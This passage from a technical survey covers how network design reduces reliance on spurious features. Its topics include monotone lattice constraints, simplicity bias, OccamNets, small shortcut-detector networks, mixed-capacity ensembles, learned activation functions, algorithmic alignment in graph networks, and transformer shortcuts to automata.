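Lattice networks take a different approach. A lattice is a table of learned values at the points of a grid, and it fills in the space between them by interpolation. With two inputs between 0 and 1 and a value θ at each corner of the square, the effect of the first input is

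∂f/∂x₁ = (1 − x₂)(θ₁₀ − θ₀₀) + x₂(θ₁₁ − θ₀₁)

The output never decreases as x₁ increases if θ₁₀ is at least θ₀₀ and θ₁₁ is at least θ₀₁. *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (2015) proves that such comparisons between neighbouring values are necessary and sufficient for monotonicity. If all D inputs are monotone, there are D × 2^(D−1) comparisons, or 5,120 for ten inputs.

Deep lattice networks stack layers that each preserve order, and they can impose monotonicity on any chosen inputs without restricting the others, as *Regularization Strategies for Quantile Regression* (2021) explains. The forecasting model in *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks* (2025) does this in its linear embedding layer, using non-negative weights for the monotone inputs and a separate set of unrestricted weights for the rest. Designers can also train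 a less restricted network and check afterwards whether it is monotone. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) checks a deep network two layers at a time. If every pair of layers is monotone, so is the whole network, but a monotone network can still fail the check.

### What a monotone constraint repairs and what it leaves

Monotone constraints work well against errors caused by sparse data. The pneumonia model predicted a drop in risk above age 100, where there were very few patients, and Caruana proposes in his slides to remove it by enforcing monotonicity.

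The constraint guarantees that adding asthma to a patient's record, with everything else unchanged, never lowers the predicted risk. But a negative effect would still fit the training data better, so the best fit the constraint allows will usually set the effect to zero. The model then ignores asthma instead of treating it as a danger. For asthma to raise the predicted risk, someone has to set the size of the increase using medical knowledge.

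The constraint also leaves the model free to use inputs that stand in for asthma. One of the 46 inputs was wheezing. Suppose that 10% of patients have asthma, and that 80% of them wheeze, compared with 10% of the other patients. Suppose also that asthma lowers the recorded risk score by 1 and that wheezing has no effect of its own. A linear model fitted by least squares then gives these weights:

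without the constraint: asthma −1, wheezing 0

with the constraint: asthma 0, wheezing −0.45

Patients with asthma still score 0.31 lower on average than patients without it. Patients who wheeze but don't have asthma now get a lower score too, although nothing in the data suggested that they were safer. The model satisfies the constraint because the constraint covers only changes in asthma with wheezing held fixed.

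Caruana and colleagues point out that removing an input and retraining the model would change the curves for the remaining inputs. Editing the asthma term after training avoids this, because the other terms stay as they were when the model could use asthma to explain the difference. The edit does not correct any part of the pattern that those terms had already learned, such as the lower risk for chronic lung disease. Designers could also constrain the terms for wheezing and chronic lung disease, if they know whether each should raise or lower the predicted risk. Even then, the model would have little evidence of how dangerous pneumonia is for an asthmatic patient at home, because most asthmatic patients in the data had received intensive care.

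## Limiting depth, image area and capacity, and changing activation functions

To build in a symmetry or a monotone response, designers need to know how the right answer changes with the input. Sometimes they can only guess whether the intended or the spurious signal is simpler. They can then push the network towards simple solutions if they guess the intended signal, or away from them if they guess the spurious one. Researchers have reported that both approaches, mostly using soft constraints, reduce reliance on shortcuts.

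### Where simplicity bias comes from

Many researchers have attributed the simplicity bias of common networks to gradient descent. One way to check is to leave out training, set the weights at random and look at the function the network computes. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, did this 100 million times with a ten-layer network that takes seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore 2^128 possible functions. The researchers measured a function's complexity K by how well its list of 128 outputs compresses. The probability of drawing a particular function f fell steeply as its complexity rose, in line with a bound from earlier work,

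P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK + b)

where a and b are constants.

The fall has to be this steep because complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so if P(f) is proportional to 2^(−aK), the total probability of all functions with complexity K is proportional to

2^K × 2^(−aK) = 2^((1 − a)K)

With a = 1, every level of complexity is equally likely. With a = 0.5, a single function of complexity 40 is 1,024 times less likely than a single function of complexity 20, but all the functions of complexity 40 together are 1,024 times more likely than all those of complexity 20.

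Mingard and colleagues weakened the networks' simplicity bias by using tanh activations and larger initial weights. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2^64 functions fit any such training set perfectly, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than guessing. On simple target functions, the networks with a weaker bias generalised much worse than those with a strong one. On very complex targets, both did poorly. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that simplicity bias helps only because the problems people give to networks tend to have simple structure.

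Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, looked for the components responsible. They also used random weights, and broke each network's function down into waves of different frequencies. Their main measure of complexity is the average frequency, weighted by the strength s_k of the wave with frequency k:

C = Σ k s_k / Σ s_k

A function with strength 0.9 at frequency 1 and 0.1 at frequency 10 has a complexity of 1.9. Swapping the two strengths raises the complexity to 9.1.

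Almost all the random ReLU networks computed low-frequency functions, regardless of depth or weight size. With tanh or sine activations, the complexity of the functions rose sharply with both depth and weight size. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, lowered complexity for every activation function, while multiplying internal signals by one another raised it. The number of units in a layer had no effect. Because depth barely changes the complexity that ReLU networks are biased toward, this measure does not explain why Hermann and colleagues found more shortcut bias in deeper ones. The researchers also built a network with no bias toward any frequency and found it practically useless.

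Strictly limiting complexity is riskier than preferring simplicity. In another experiment, Mingard and colleagues discarded every function above a chosen complexity. When the limit was below the target's complexity, the learners typically could not fit the training data. Raising the limit above the target's complexity made little difference to the network with a strong simplicity bias, which rarely learned the more complex functions this allowed. As with a linear model on the XOR task, a limit set too low can leave the network able to learn only the shortcut.

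### How OccamNets limit depth and image area

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2022), in *OccamNets*, designed convolutional networks that favour using as little depth and as few image locations as each picture needs. The name refers to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler explanation. Their main version starts from ResNet-18, whose layers form four blocks, and adds an exit after each block. A picture passes through the network as follows:

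1. A block produces a feature map, and two further convolutional layers in the exit process it.
2. A third layer turns the result into a class activation map, which gives every location a score for every class. The exit's prediction is the average of these scores over the image.
3. A small gate outputs a number g between 0 and 1, an estimate of whether the prediction is right. If g is at least 0.5, the network stops and returns the prediction. Otherwise, the picture goes on to the next block.

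The first exit serves only in training, so the earliest possible stop is after the second block. During training, every picture passes through all four blocks, and the network minimises the sum of three losses:

L = L_output + 0.1 L_suppression + L_gate

The suppression loss limits the image area that influences the prediction. At each location, a softmax turns the class scores into probabilities. The loss penalises the difference between these probabilities and a uniform distribution wherever the probability of the true class is below its average over the image. Suppose there are ten classes, and the true class has probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 at four locations. The average is 0.5, so the loss pushes the last two locations towards a probability of 0.1 for every class, which leaves them with no influence on the prediction. The loss does not depend on where the object is, so it suppresses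 the animal if the grass supports "cow" more strongly than the animal does.

The output loss adds up the classification errors of the exits, with a different weight for each picture. The first exit's weight is p³, where p is the probability that it already gives to the true class. A picture with p = 0.9 has a weight of 0.73 and one with p = 0.3 has a weight of 0.03, so this exit concentrates on the pictures it finds easy. For each later exit j, the weight depends on the gate before it:

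W_j = 1 − g_(j−1) + 0.1

A picture has a weight of 0.2 if the previous gate outputs 0.9, and a weight of 1 if the gate outputs 0.1. Later exits therefore learn more from pictures that earlier exits get wrong.

The gate loss trains each gate to output 1 when its exit's prediction is right and 0 when it is wrong. It divides the error on the right and wrong groups by the square root of each group's size, so that the larger group does not dominate. The gate's targets stop updating once the exit reaches a set training accuracy. Otherwise, if an exit fitted all the training pictures, its gate would learn to stop every picture there.

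### What the exits and the suppression loss contribute

Shrestha and colleagues tested the design on three datasets. Biased MNIST places a handwritten digit in one cell of a 5-by-5 grid and ties it to six spurious signals: its size, its colour, the texture and colour of the background, and the shape and colour of accompanying letters. Each signal matches the digit in 95% of the training images but only by chance in the test images. COCO-on-Places pastes objects onto scenes, and its hardest test uses scenes that appeared in training but were not associated with those objects. BAR contains real photographs of six actions, such as climbing, and the settings differ between training and testing.

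The table compares these networks with an ordinary ResNet-18 and with one trained with predictive group invariance, a loss that penalises differences in predictions between common and rare groups of the same class.

| Network | Biased MNIST | COCO-on-Places | BAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 36.8% | 35.6% | 51.3% |
| ResNet-18 with predictive group invariance | 48.6% | 42.7% | 53.6% |
| OccamNet | 65.0% | 43.4% | 52.6% |
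| OccamNet with one exit at the end | 35.9% | 35.0% | – |
| OccamNet without the suppression loss | 48.2% | 37.1% | – |
| OccamNet with equal weights for all pictures | 66.3% | 40.8% | – |

The improvement on Biased MNIST is large, and OccamNet achieved it without the group labels that the competing method needed, although its settings were tuned on unbiased validation images. The 1.3-point gain on BAR is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was 1.9 points for both networks. The design lowered accuracy only slightly on ordinary tests, from 84.9% to 84.0% on COCO-on-Places images with the usual backgrounds. The appendix to *OccamNets* reports that a version with as many weights as ResNet-18 did slightly better on all three datasets, so the gains do not come from OccamNet having fewer weights.

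Much of the effect depends on the suppression loss rather than on the network's structure. Removing this loss takes away 16.8 of the 28.2 points gained on Biased MNIST and 6.3 of the 7.8 gained on COCO-on-Places. But the loss does not work alone, since the version with one exit did slightly worse than ResNet-18. The loss and the multiple exits seem to help each other, perhaps because the loss also acts on the class maps of the earlier exits, whose locations have smaller receptive fields and mix in less of the background.

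Early stopping saves computation on easy pictures, but it doesn't explain the network's resistance to shortcuts, which comes much more from training the extra exits. On the full Biased MNIST test set, the three exits used in testing got 65.1%, 65.5% and 65.5% of pictures right, so a network that always used its full depth would have done as well as one that stopped early. In another run, a change to how the gate loss balances the two groups cut the share of pictures stopping at the earliest exit from 59.8% to 8.8%, and accuracy barely changed.

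The gates may themselves rely on the spurious signal. On COCO-on-Places, the network stopped at the earliest exit for 54.6% of pictures with the usual backgrounds, and 94.7% of those predictions were right. It stopped there for 39.4% of pictures with familiar backgrounds that did not match the object, and only 27.5% of the predictions were right. With entirely new backgrounds, it stopped there for only 13.1% of pictures. A familiar background apparently makes a gate confident whether or not it matches the object, so the network stops early on some of the pictures where the shortcut is most misleading.

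With image regions suppressed, accuracy on Biased MNIST was about the same whether the letters matched the digit (64.7%) or not (65.1%), while ResNet-18 reached 46.7% and 35.7%. The letters are in different grid cells from the digit, so the network can ignore their locations. The digit's colour is at the same locations as its shape, and the gap for colour stayed large, with accuracy of 96.3% when the colour matched and 61.5% when it did not.

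This method assumes that the intended signal is compact, whereas the lens network described earlier assumes that the shortcut is compact. The suppression loss could do harm when an X-ray has a marker in the corner, because the few locations with the highest confidence may be on the marker.

### Small networks as shortcut detectors

In *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021) argue that any simple solution a network finds for recognising objects is probably a shortcut, because the ability took millions of years to evolve and engineers have worked on it for decades. A network too small to learn anything but simple solutions can therefore be used to detect shortcuts.

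The detector can warn that a whole dataset contains a shortcut. The warning sign is a small difference in accuracy between a small network and a large one. A network with no hidden layer and a 56-layer ResNet were trained on handwritten digits whose colour revealed the answer. They scored 97.0% and 99.9% on coloured test digits, but 61.7% and 38.4% on ordinary digits. However, a small network can also do well because the task is easy. When both networks were trained on ordinary digits, the small one still scored 90.8%, so the warning is hard to interpret without knowing how large the difference should be. The sign is clearer on a harder task. A small network got 8.5% right on ordinary photographs from 200 classes, but 70.1% when each class had its own artificial texture.

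The small network can also help to train the large one. It trains first, and each training picture i then receives a weight

w_i = 1 − p_i

where p_i is the probability that the small network gives to the true class. The large network's loss uses these weights, divided by their sum over each batch. For three pictures with p = 0.95, 0.5 and 0.2, the weights are 0.05, 0.5 and 0.8, and after division they are 0.04, 0.37 and 0.59. The picture that the small network finds easy then has almost no effect on training.

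Dagaev and colleagues tested this on all 45 pairs of classes in CIFAR-10. They marked 30% of the training pictures in each class with either a short red or blue line in the corner or a faint noise pattern across the whole picture. The small network had one convolutional layer with four channels and a linear activation function, followed by a classifier. A large network trained in the usual way did well when the marks matched the class and poorly when they were swapped. When trained with the weights, it was similarly accurate whether the marks were matching, missing or swapped.

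The detector had to be small. Given only the weights from the small network, a simple classifier could tell which pictures had a line with 91.5% accuracy. With weights from a second large network, its accuracy was 70.0%, the same as always answering "no line", since 70% of the pictures had no line. A large network also learns to classify the pictures without a line, so its weights do not separate the two kinds.

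The method loses its effect when every training picture contains the shortcut. If every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, the small network classifies all the pictures about equally well and gives them about equal weights. After dividing by the sum, each weight in a batch of n pictures is about 1/n, as in ordinary training. The method also tended to help less when the intended signal was easy to learn, as with frogs and ships, probably because the small network learned something about the objects themselves.

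### Training a small and a large network together

Reweighting removes the influence of whole pictures, even though a picture with a shortcut also shows the object. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, keep all the examples and instead divide the patterns between two networks. A small network f_l and a large network f_h train together, and their joint prediction is

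ŷ = softmax(log f_h + log f_l + log p)

where p contains the frequency of each class. The total loss is the error of the joint prediction plus 0.2 times the error of the small network on its own. The second term makes it cheaper to store simple patterns in the small network. After training, only the large network makes predictions.

For example, suppose that cows and camels are equally common and that the small network has learned to tell them apart by the ground. For a cow on grass, it gives odds of 19 to 1 in favour of "cow". If the large network has no preference, the joint prediction gives the right answer a probability of 0.95. The gradient on the large network's output is proportional to the difference between this probability and 1, which is 0.05. For a cow on sand, the small network gives odds of 19 to 1 in favour of "camel", so the right answer gets a probability of 0.05 and the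 difference is 0.95. The cow on sand therefore has 19 times as much influence on the large network as the cow on grass. The method uses gradient starvation deliberately, by keeping the dominant signal in a small network that the designers later discard.

Both networks might still learn the same pattern, so Clark and colleagues add a step to keep them apart. If the features x_h and x_l of the two networks are independent once the label y is known, then

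P(y | x_h, x_l) ∝ P(y | x_h) P(y | x_l) / P(y)

On every batch, the method fits each network's final classifier separately, so that each gives the best prediction from its own features. It then combines the two predictions by this rule, which counts shared evidence twice. For example, if both networks use the same clue, which gives odds of 4 to 1, the combined odds are 16 to 1, so the confidence is 94% when it should be 80%. Removing the clue from one network therefore lowers the loss.

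Tests of the method used several tasks with known shortcuts. In one, the background colour matched the digit in 90% of training pictures. Another involved questions about pictures, and the usual answers to a type of question changed between training and testing. A third was to judge whether one sentence implies another, and many of the pairs shared most of their words. A fourth used photographs of animals in misleading surroundings.

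| Task | Large network alone, shifted test | Ensemble, shifted test | Large network alone, ordinary test | Ensemble, ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 67.76% | 81.21% | 95.46% | 93.92% |
| Questions about pictures | 57.65% | 68.44% | 76.95% | 74.03% |
| Sentence pairs | 61.04% | 64.43% | 84.28% | 83.28% |
| Animals | 78.42% | 80.01% | 90.70% | 90.05% |

The question-answering result includes a correction for useful simple patterns. For example, a question that begins with "how many" needs a numerical answer, and the small network will learn this rule. The method therefore uses the small network to rule out answers to which it assigns extremely low probability. Without this correction, accuracy on the shifted test was 66.10%.

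The gain on animals was small. A large network trained with a model built specifically to capture the background reached 87.71% accuracy, so most of the shortcut apparently remained. The independence step lowered accuracy on animals from 80.97% to 80.01%.

Whether the method works depends on the small network's capacity. When Clark and colleagues used two networks of the same size, the result was often worse than ordinary training. When they trained the small network first and then froze it, accuracy sometimes fell close to chance. Their small networks could learn much of the real task (the one for animals was about 81% accurate on its own), so the large network learned to avoid good solutions along with bad ones. Dagaev and colleagues could train their detector separately because it was far weaker. Neither group offers a reliable way to choose the capacity without knowing the shortcut or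 testing on shifted data.

### An audit with no hidden layer

*Fairness is Not Flat* (Rodriguez-Alvarez, 2026) uses the weights of a small network to select which inputs to delete. The network has no hidden layer and is trained on census records to predict whether a person has a high income. The method deletes any input whose absolute weight is more than twice the average. This flagged capital gains, whose weight of 23.63 exceeded the threshold of 8.71. A second network trained on the remaining inputs reached about 82.7% accuracy once it had at least 16 hidden units. Changing a person's record to "husband" altered 7.66% of its predictions, compared with 21.18% for a network trained on all the inputs.

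This is weak evidence that the method finds spurious signals. The rule measures only the size of a weight, so it would also delete an intended signal with a simple, strong effect. The size of a weight also depends on the units of the input. Capital gains are a form of income, so they may be a legitimate predictor. The second network ignored false capital gains in every test, but only because it no longer received that input. The lower sensitivity to "husband" is more interesting, since that input remained, but the short paper covers only one dataset and does not report variation between runs.

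### Learned activation functions

Instead of training a second network, designers can change what the main network finds simple. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, replaced ReLU with activation functions learned for each task. They describe an activation function by its values at about 50 points between −5 and 5, joined by straight lines, so it can be smooth, jagged or wavy. The values come from a procedure with two levels:

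1. The inner level starts a network with new random weights and trains it on part of the data, keeping the activation function fixed.
2. The outer level measures the network's loss on separate validation data and adjusts the activation function to lower it.
3. The procedure repeats with new starting weights and a new division of the data, until the validation results get worse.

The weights are reinitialized each time, so the activation function cannot depend on one particular network. Designers can use it in place of ReLU in later training. If they choose validation data in which the spurious signal no longer predicts the label, the outer level will search for an activation function that favours the intended signal.

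Teney and colleagues tested this on collages that join a handwritten digit from MNIST to a photograph from CIFAR-10. In the training collages, both parts predict the label. In each of two test sets, one part still predicts the label and the other is random. A fully connected ReLU network relied only on the digit. When only the photograph predicted the label, the network's accuracy was no better than the 10% expected from guessing.

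The researchers then learned one activation function with validation data in which only the photograph was informative, and another with data in which only the digit was. Each function shifted the network's reliance towards the part that was informative in its validation data. The training collages and the rest of the architecture were the same in both cases, so gradient descent does not inevitably make a network rely on the digit.

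The shift towards the photograph was incomplete, and accuracy on photographs stayed below that of a network trained on collages where only the photograph predicted the label. With long enough training, the network came to rely mainly on the digit again, so the benefit depended on stopping early. The activation function changes which signal the network learns first, but both signals still lower the training loss, so the network can still come to use the digit later. Teney and colleagues do not claim to have a practical method against distribution shift. The result also depends on validation data that already separate the two signals.

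Their other experiments show when a preference for simple functions hurts performance. They measured complexity by how much a network's output changes along a straight line between two training examples. Outputs of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1 give a total change of 1, while outputs of 0, 1, 0 and 1 give 3. For ordinary image classification, learned activation functions barely improved on ReLU, and those that started from ReLU ended up close to GeLU, a widely used smooth version of it. On 16 tabular datasets, where a small change in the input, such as a different day of the week, can flip the right answer, learned functions closed the gap between neural networks and decision trees. The best level of complexity varied by dataset. On modular addition, where the answer returns to zero after reaching a maximum, networks with a learned, wave-like function converged about ten times faster than ReLU networks.

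### Which signal has to be simpler

The two approaches lead to opposite recommendations because they suit opposite situations. When the intended signal is simpler than the spurious one, a preference for simple solutions helps the network find it. A small detector is harmful in this case because it learns the intended signal and steers the large network away from it. The detector helps when the spurious signal is simpler, but a stronger preference for simplicity then makes the network more likely to use the shortcut. If the two signals are about equally simple, a small network learns both or neither, so its predictions can't separate them.

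By this account, the success of OccamNets on Biased MNIST seems surprising because a digit's colour is simpler than its shape. Part of the explanation is that Shrestha and colleagues use "simple" in a different sense. They describe the simple solution as using the digit's shape alone and the complex one as using every clue in the picture. Limiting the image area fits this idea when the other clues lie away from the digit, as the letters do, but it doesn't explain why a network would use the digit's shape rather than its colour.

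The design also makes the opposite assumption. The first exit resembles a shortcut detector, because it learns the easy patterns and is not used in testing, and later exits give less weight to images that earlier exits classify correctly. In an ablation, weighting all images equally lowered accuracy by 2.6 points on COCO-on-Places but raised it by 1.3 points on Biased MNIST, which suggests that the weighting has a mixed effect.

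Most of the shortcuts described so far, such as ink on skin, tinted photographs and marks in the corner of an X-ray, are probably simpler than the signals they replace. For these, a small detector or an activation function that favours complex patterns is more promising. But the spurious signal can be the more complex one when the same dataset is used for a different task. If the network is meant to read the digit in the collages, the photograph is the spurious signal. The ordinary ReLU network already ignores the photograph, and an activation function that favours complex patterns would introduce a shortcut.

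## Building the steps of a known algorithm into the network

Designers who know how to compute the right answer can build the steps of that computation into the network, leaving only small parts to be learned in training. They don't have to guess which signal is simpler. This makes the intended computation easier to learn, although the network can still use a spurious signal.

### Algorithmic alignment

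Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, use the term algorithmic alignment for the degree to which a network's parts match the steps of an algorithm. They consider a network made of n modules, each a small fully connected network, and a function g that gives the right answers. Suppose that the network computes g exactly when the functions f_1, …, f_n take the place of its modules. The sample complexity C(f_i) is the smallest number of training examples from which a module learns f_i to within a chosen error on nearly all inputs. The network aligns with g at the value M if

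n × max_i C(f_i) ≤ M

A small M means good alignment. If a network has four modules and the hardest step takes 500 examples to learn, M is 4 × 500 = 2,000. If a single module has to learn the whole computation and needs 100,000 examples, M is 100,000.

Xu and colleagues prove that about M examples are then enough to learn g. The proof assumes that designers train the modules one after another, giving each the correct result of its own step. In practice, training data usually include only the final answer. The survey *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (2022) adds that the best alignment can be hard to find, although any alignment gives a valid bound.

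In one example task, the input is ten objects, each described by one number, and the answer is the sum of the squared differences between all pairs. A fully connected network that receives all ten numbers at once has to learn a separate term for each of the 100 ordered pairs. A graph network applies the same module to every pair and adds the results, so the module has only one term to learn. The bound on the number of training examples needed is lower for the graph network by a factor that grows with the square of the number of objects.

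Building an algorithm's steps into the network is a soft constraint, because a fully connected network can represent every function that a graph network can, but the two differ in how well they generalise. In one experiment, networks had to find the difference in value between the most and least valuable treasures in a set. All the networks fitted the training data perfectly, but the fully connected network got only 9% of the test problems right. Deep Sets, which applies one module to each object and adds the results, got 96%. When the treasures arrived sorted by value, the fully connected network scored perfectly, because it only had to subtract the first value from the last.

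Deep Sets got only 21% right when the task was to name the colours of the two treasures farthest apart, while graph networks got more than 90%. A distance depends on two objects at once, and in general a sum of separate terms for each object can't represent it.

### Shortest paths on a four-node graph

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by edges. Consider a graph with nodes S, A, B and C and these edge lengths:

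S–A 1, S–B 4, A–B 2, A–C 6, B–C 1

The Bellman-Ford algorithm finds the shortest distance from S to every node. It starts with 0 at S and infinity elsewhere, and then repeats one update at every node u:

d(u) ← min over neighbours v of [d(v) + length(v, u)]

Each node also keeps its old distance if that is smaller. The distances change as follows:

| Round | S | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
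| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | ∞ |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

In round 3, node C compares 1 + 6 through A with 3 + 1 through B and keeps 4. Further rounds change nothing.

A graph network has the same loop as the Bellman-Ford shortest-path algorithm. Each node holds an embedding, and in every round a module computes a message from each neighbour's embedding and the length of the edge between them. The node then combines the messages into its new embedding. If it takes their minimum, the module only has to learn the sum d(v) + length(v, u), where d(v) is the current distance estimate for neighbour v of node u. A fully connected network would have to learn the whole loop.

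Most graph networks add the messages instead. Adding 7 and 4 at node C gives 11, so the modules have to produce the minimum some other way. They could turn each candidate distance x into e^(−x) before the addition and take a negative logarithm afterwards:

−log(e^(−7) + e^(−4)) ≈ 3.95

This is close to 4, but the modules now have two curved functions to learn instead of a simple sum.

A network can do this on data similar to its training data. Xu and colleagues used sum aggregation in a game based on shortest paths, where the network also had to learn the cost of each move. A graph network with four rounds reached 94% accuracy and one with seven rounds reached 95%, while networks with fewer than four rounds generalised poorly. Doubling the training set from 40,000 to 80,000 examples raised the four-round network's accuracy by 23%, compared with 0.2% for Deep Sets.

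Dynamic programming solves a problem, such as finding a shortest path, by building on the answers to smaller ones. According to *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers* (2022), graph networks have become the main tool for teaching networks to execute algorithms because they match dynamic programming. The paper also notes that graph networks do not generalise easily beyond their training data.

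### Why ReLU networks continue in a straight line

The difference between minimum and sum aggregation matters most outside the range of the training data. A ReLU unit outputs either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs. As the input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction, each unit in a network with one hidden layer switches between the two at most once. After the last switch, the network's output changes linearly.

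In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) also prove that the gap between the network's slope and its final slope shrinks at least as fast as 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. The proof covers very wide networks with one hidden layer. In experiments with other widths and depths, a straight line explained more than 99% of the variation in the predictions outside the training range.

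Suppose a network has learned x² perfectly for inputs between −2 and 2, and continues in a straight line outside that range with the slope it has at the edge. At x = 10 it predicts 4 + 4 × 8 = 36 instead of 100. A network that has learned the exponential and the logarithm in the shortest-path example has the same problem once the paths are longer than those in training, but a module that has learned d(v) + length(v, u) does not, because a sum is linear.

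Xu and colleagues therefore propose a stricter condition, linear algorithmic alignment, in which the structure or the input already contains every nonlinear step and the modules need to learn only linear functions. They tested it on graphs with sizes, shapes, edge lengths and node features not seen in training. Networks with a built-in minimum extrapolated well on shortest paths, while networks with sum aggregation did not. The built-in minimum made less difference on data like the training data, so testing only on such data would have understated its value.

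Designers can also put the nonlinear step into the input. One of the tasks was to predict the motion of several bodies under gravity, where the force depends on the inverse square of distance. The researchers gave the network, for each pair of bodies, the quantity

m_v (x_v − x_u) / ‖x_v − x_u‖³

where m_v is the mass of body v and x its position. The network could already have computed this from the masses and positions, so it gained no new information. It nevertheless extrapolated better to unseen masses and distances, because the modules had only linear functions left to learn.

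### The training data still have to separate the steps

Even a linear step needs suitable training data. Xu and colleagues prove that a wide ReLU network learns a linear function correctly for all inputs if it has enough training inputs and they extend in every direction from the origin. A spurious correlation can break this condition, as in their example of a set of pictures where camels appear only in deserts. The training data then lack some combinations of features, and the network may extrapolate incorrectly in those directions.

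A well-aligned module can also learn a shortcut. Suppose every edge in the training graphs has length 1. A module that outputs d(v) + 1 and ignores the edge length then fits the data perfectly. On the four-node graph above, it gives C a distance of 2, the smallest number of edges from S, instead of 4. The built-in minimum works correctly, so the error comes from the learned part.

Errors in the experiments also depended on the training graphs. When the task was to find the largest number of neighbours of any node, errors were higher after training on cycles, ladders and graphs in which every node has four neighbours. On the last kind, a network can be right every time by always answering 4. For shortest paths, errors were higher when the training graphs had very few or very many edges.

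### How transformers replace a sequence of steps

Many algorithms read a sequence and update a state with each new input:

q_t = δ(q_(t−1), σ_t)

Here q_t is the state after t inputs, σ_t is the latest input and δ is a fixed rule. If the number of states is finite, this is a finite automaton. Tracking parity (whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd) requires only two states.

A recurrent network fits this rule closely because it applies the same module at every step. A transformer passes the whole sequence through a fixed number of layers, usually far fewer than the number of inputs T. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied what such a network computes instead. They use "shortcut" for any solution whose depth grows more slowly than T. A shortcut in this sense can be entirely correct and need not rely on a spurious signal.

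Their general construction treats each input as a function from the old state to the new one. For parity, 1 means "swap the state" and 0 means "keep it". The sequence 1, 0, 1, 1 then takes two rounds:

1. Swap followed by keep is a swap, and swap followed by swap is a keep.
2. The resulting swap followed by the resulting keep is a swap, so the state ends as odd.

Each round doubles the number of inputs that a combined function covers, so 1,024 inputs take 10 rounds instead of 1,024 steps. In the transformer, attention retrieves an earlier function from the right distance back, and a fully connected part combines it with the current one. Liu and colleagues prove that this works for every finite automaton, with a depth proportional to the logarithm of the number of inputs.

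Many automata need even less depth. One layer is enough for parity. Attention adds up the 1s, and the fully connected part works out whether the total is even or odd. A large class of automata, called solvable, has solutions whose depth does not depend on T. For the others, a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory rules out such solutions at any reasonable width.

Training produced accurate solutions of low depth. The researchers trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on sequences of 100 inputs from 19 automata. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs with enough layers exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences from the same distribution. Individual runs were unstable, and some lost accuracy as training continued.

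Accuracy on parity fell when the share of 1s moved away from the 50% used in training. With 100 inputs and equal chances of 0 and 1, the number of 1s is usually between 35 and 65, and the probability of 80 or more is below one in a billion. If the network counts the 1s first, its fully connected part was almost certainly never trained on a total of 80, which would explain why it misclassifies such inputs. Measuring accuracy separately for each total supported this explanation.

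The training data here contain no spurious signal, since the total determines the parity of every sequence. The failure comes from computing the total, an intermediate quantity that the algorithm doesn't need. The recurrent solution never computes a total, so an unfamiliar total can't cause it to fail.

### Recurrence and position encodings

To compute parity, a recurrent module has to learn four cases, one for each pair of state and input. Even short sequences contain all four, and longer ones only repeat them. In Liu and colleagues' tests, an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, stayed perfectly accurate when the share of 1s changed and when sequences were longer than those in training. It also learned reliably when the training data revealed only some of the states, which transformers often failed to do. Recurrent networks are slower, however, because they have to take their T steps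 one after another.

Transformers have a further difficulty with length. Attention alone does not record the order of its inputs, so designers usually add a position encoding, a pattern of numbers that marks each place in the sequence. A network trained on 100 positions has never used the encoding for position 101. Liu and colleagues tried shifting the positions by a random amount during training, so that the encodings for later positions also appeared, and removing the encodings altogether. Both changes improved accuracy on longer sequences, but neither made it perfect. They remove the unfamiliar positions, but longer sequences can still produce totals that the network did not see in training.

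Two other changes together did restore perfect accuracy on parity. The transformer wrote out each state before predicting the next one, and its attention favoured recent positions. Each prediction could then use the last written state and the next input, as in a recurrent network. This also requires the T steps that the parallel solution had avoided.

A looped transformer shares weights across depth by applying one layer several times, which should encourage the layer to learn a single reusable step. The number of repetitions can depend on the length of the reasoning because the model does not have to read the inputs one at a time.

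### Alignment and deduction in a 2026 study

In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) tested ordinary and looped transformers on deduction. In each problem, the task is to determine whether a query follows from a set of facts and if-then rules. Suppose A and B are facts, A and B together imply C, and C implies D. Forward chaining, the standard algorithm, applies every rule whose premises are already established in each round. It derives C in the first round and D in the second, so the query D has a depth of 2.

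The transformers trained on randomly generated problems with up to 30 statements and a depth of up to 6. The main shifted test used problems built in levels, each following from the one before. The network had to answer directly, without writing out a proof.

Under the heading "architectural alignment", the paper groups three changes meant to bring the network closer to real deduction. Only the first concerns the network's structure:

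- **A bidirectional mask.** In a standard language model, each position attends only to earlier ones. Here, every part of the problem can attend to every other part, because a rule's premises may appear after the rule.
- **Counterfactual problems.** The researchers edited each problem to reverse its answer while changing its surface statistics as little as possible.
- **A corrective objective.** The network also learned to write out the proof. Its direct answer and its written proof drew on the same encoding of the problem, but neither could attend to the other.

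The counterfactual problems target spurious features of the random generator. For example, a problem with more rules is more likely to have a proof. The number of rules had a correlation of 0.277 with the answer, and the number of times the query appeared had a correlation of 0.431. To make a provable query unprovable, the procedure removed rules or facts until the proof failed, and usually added others that did not restore it. To make an unprovable query provable, it added one rule that completed a proof and removed another with the same conclusion. In the combined data, the two correlations fell to 0.019 and 0.078. Vompa and Tammet warn that a transformer might still learn to recognise the edited problems and use the old statistics on the rest.

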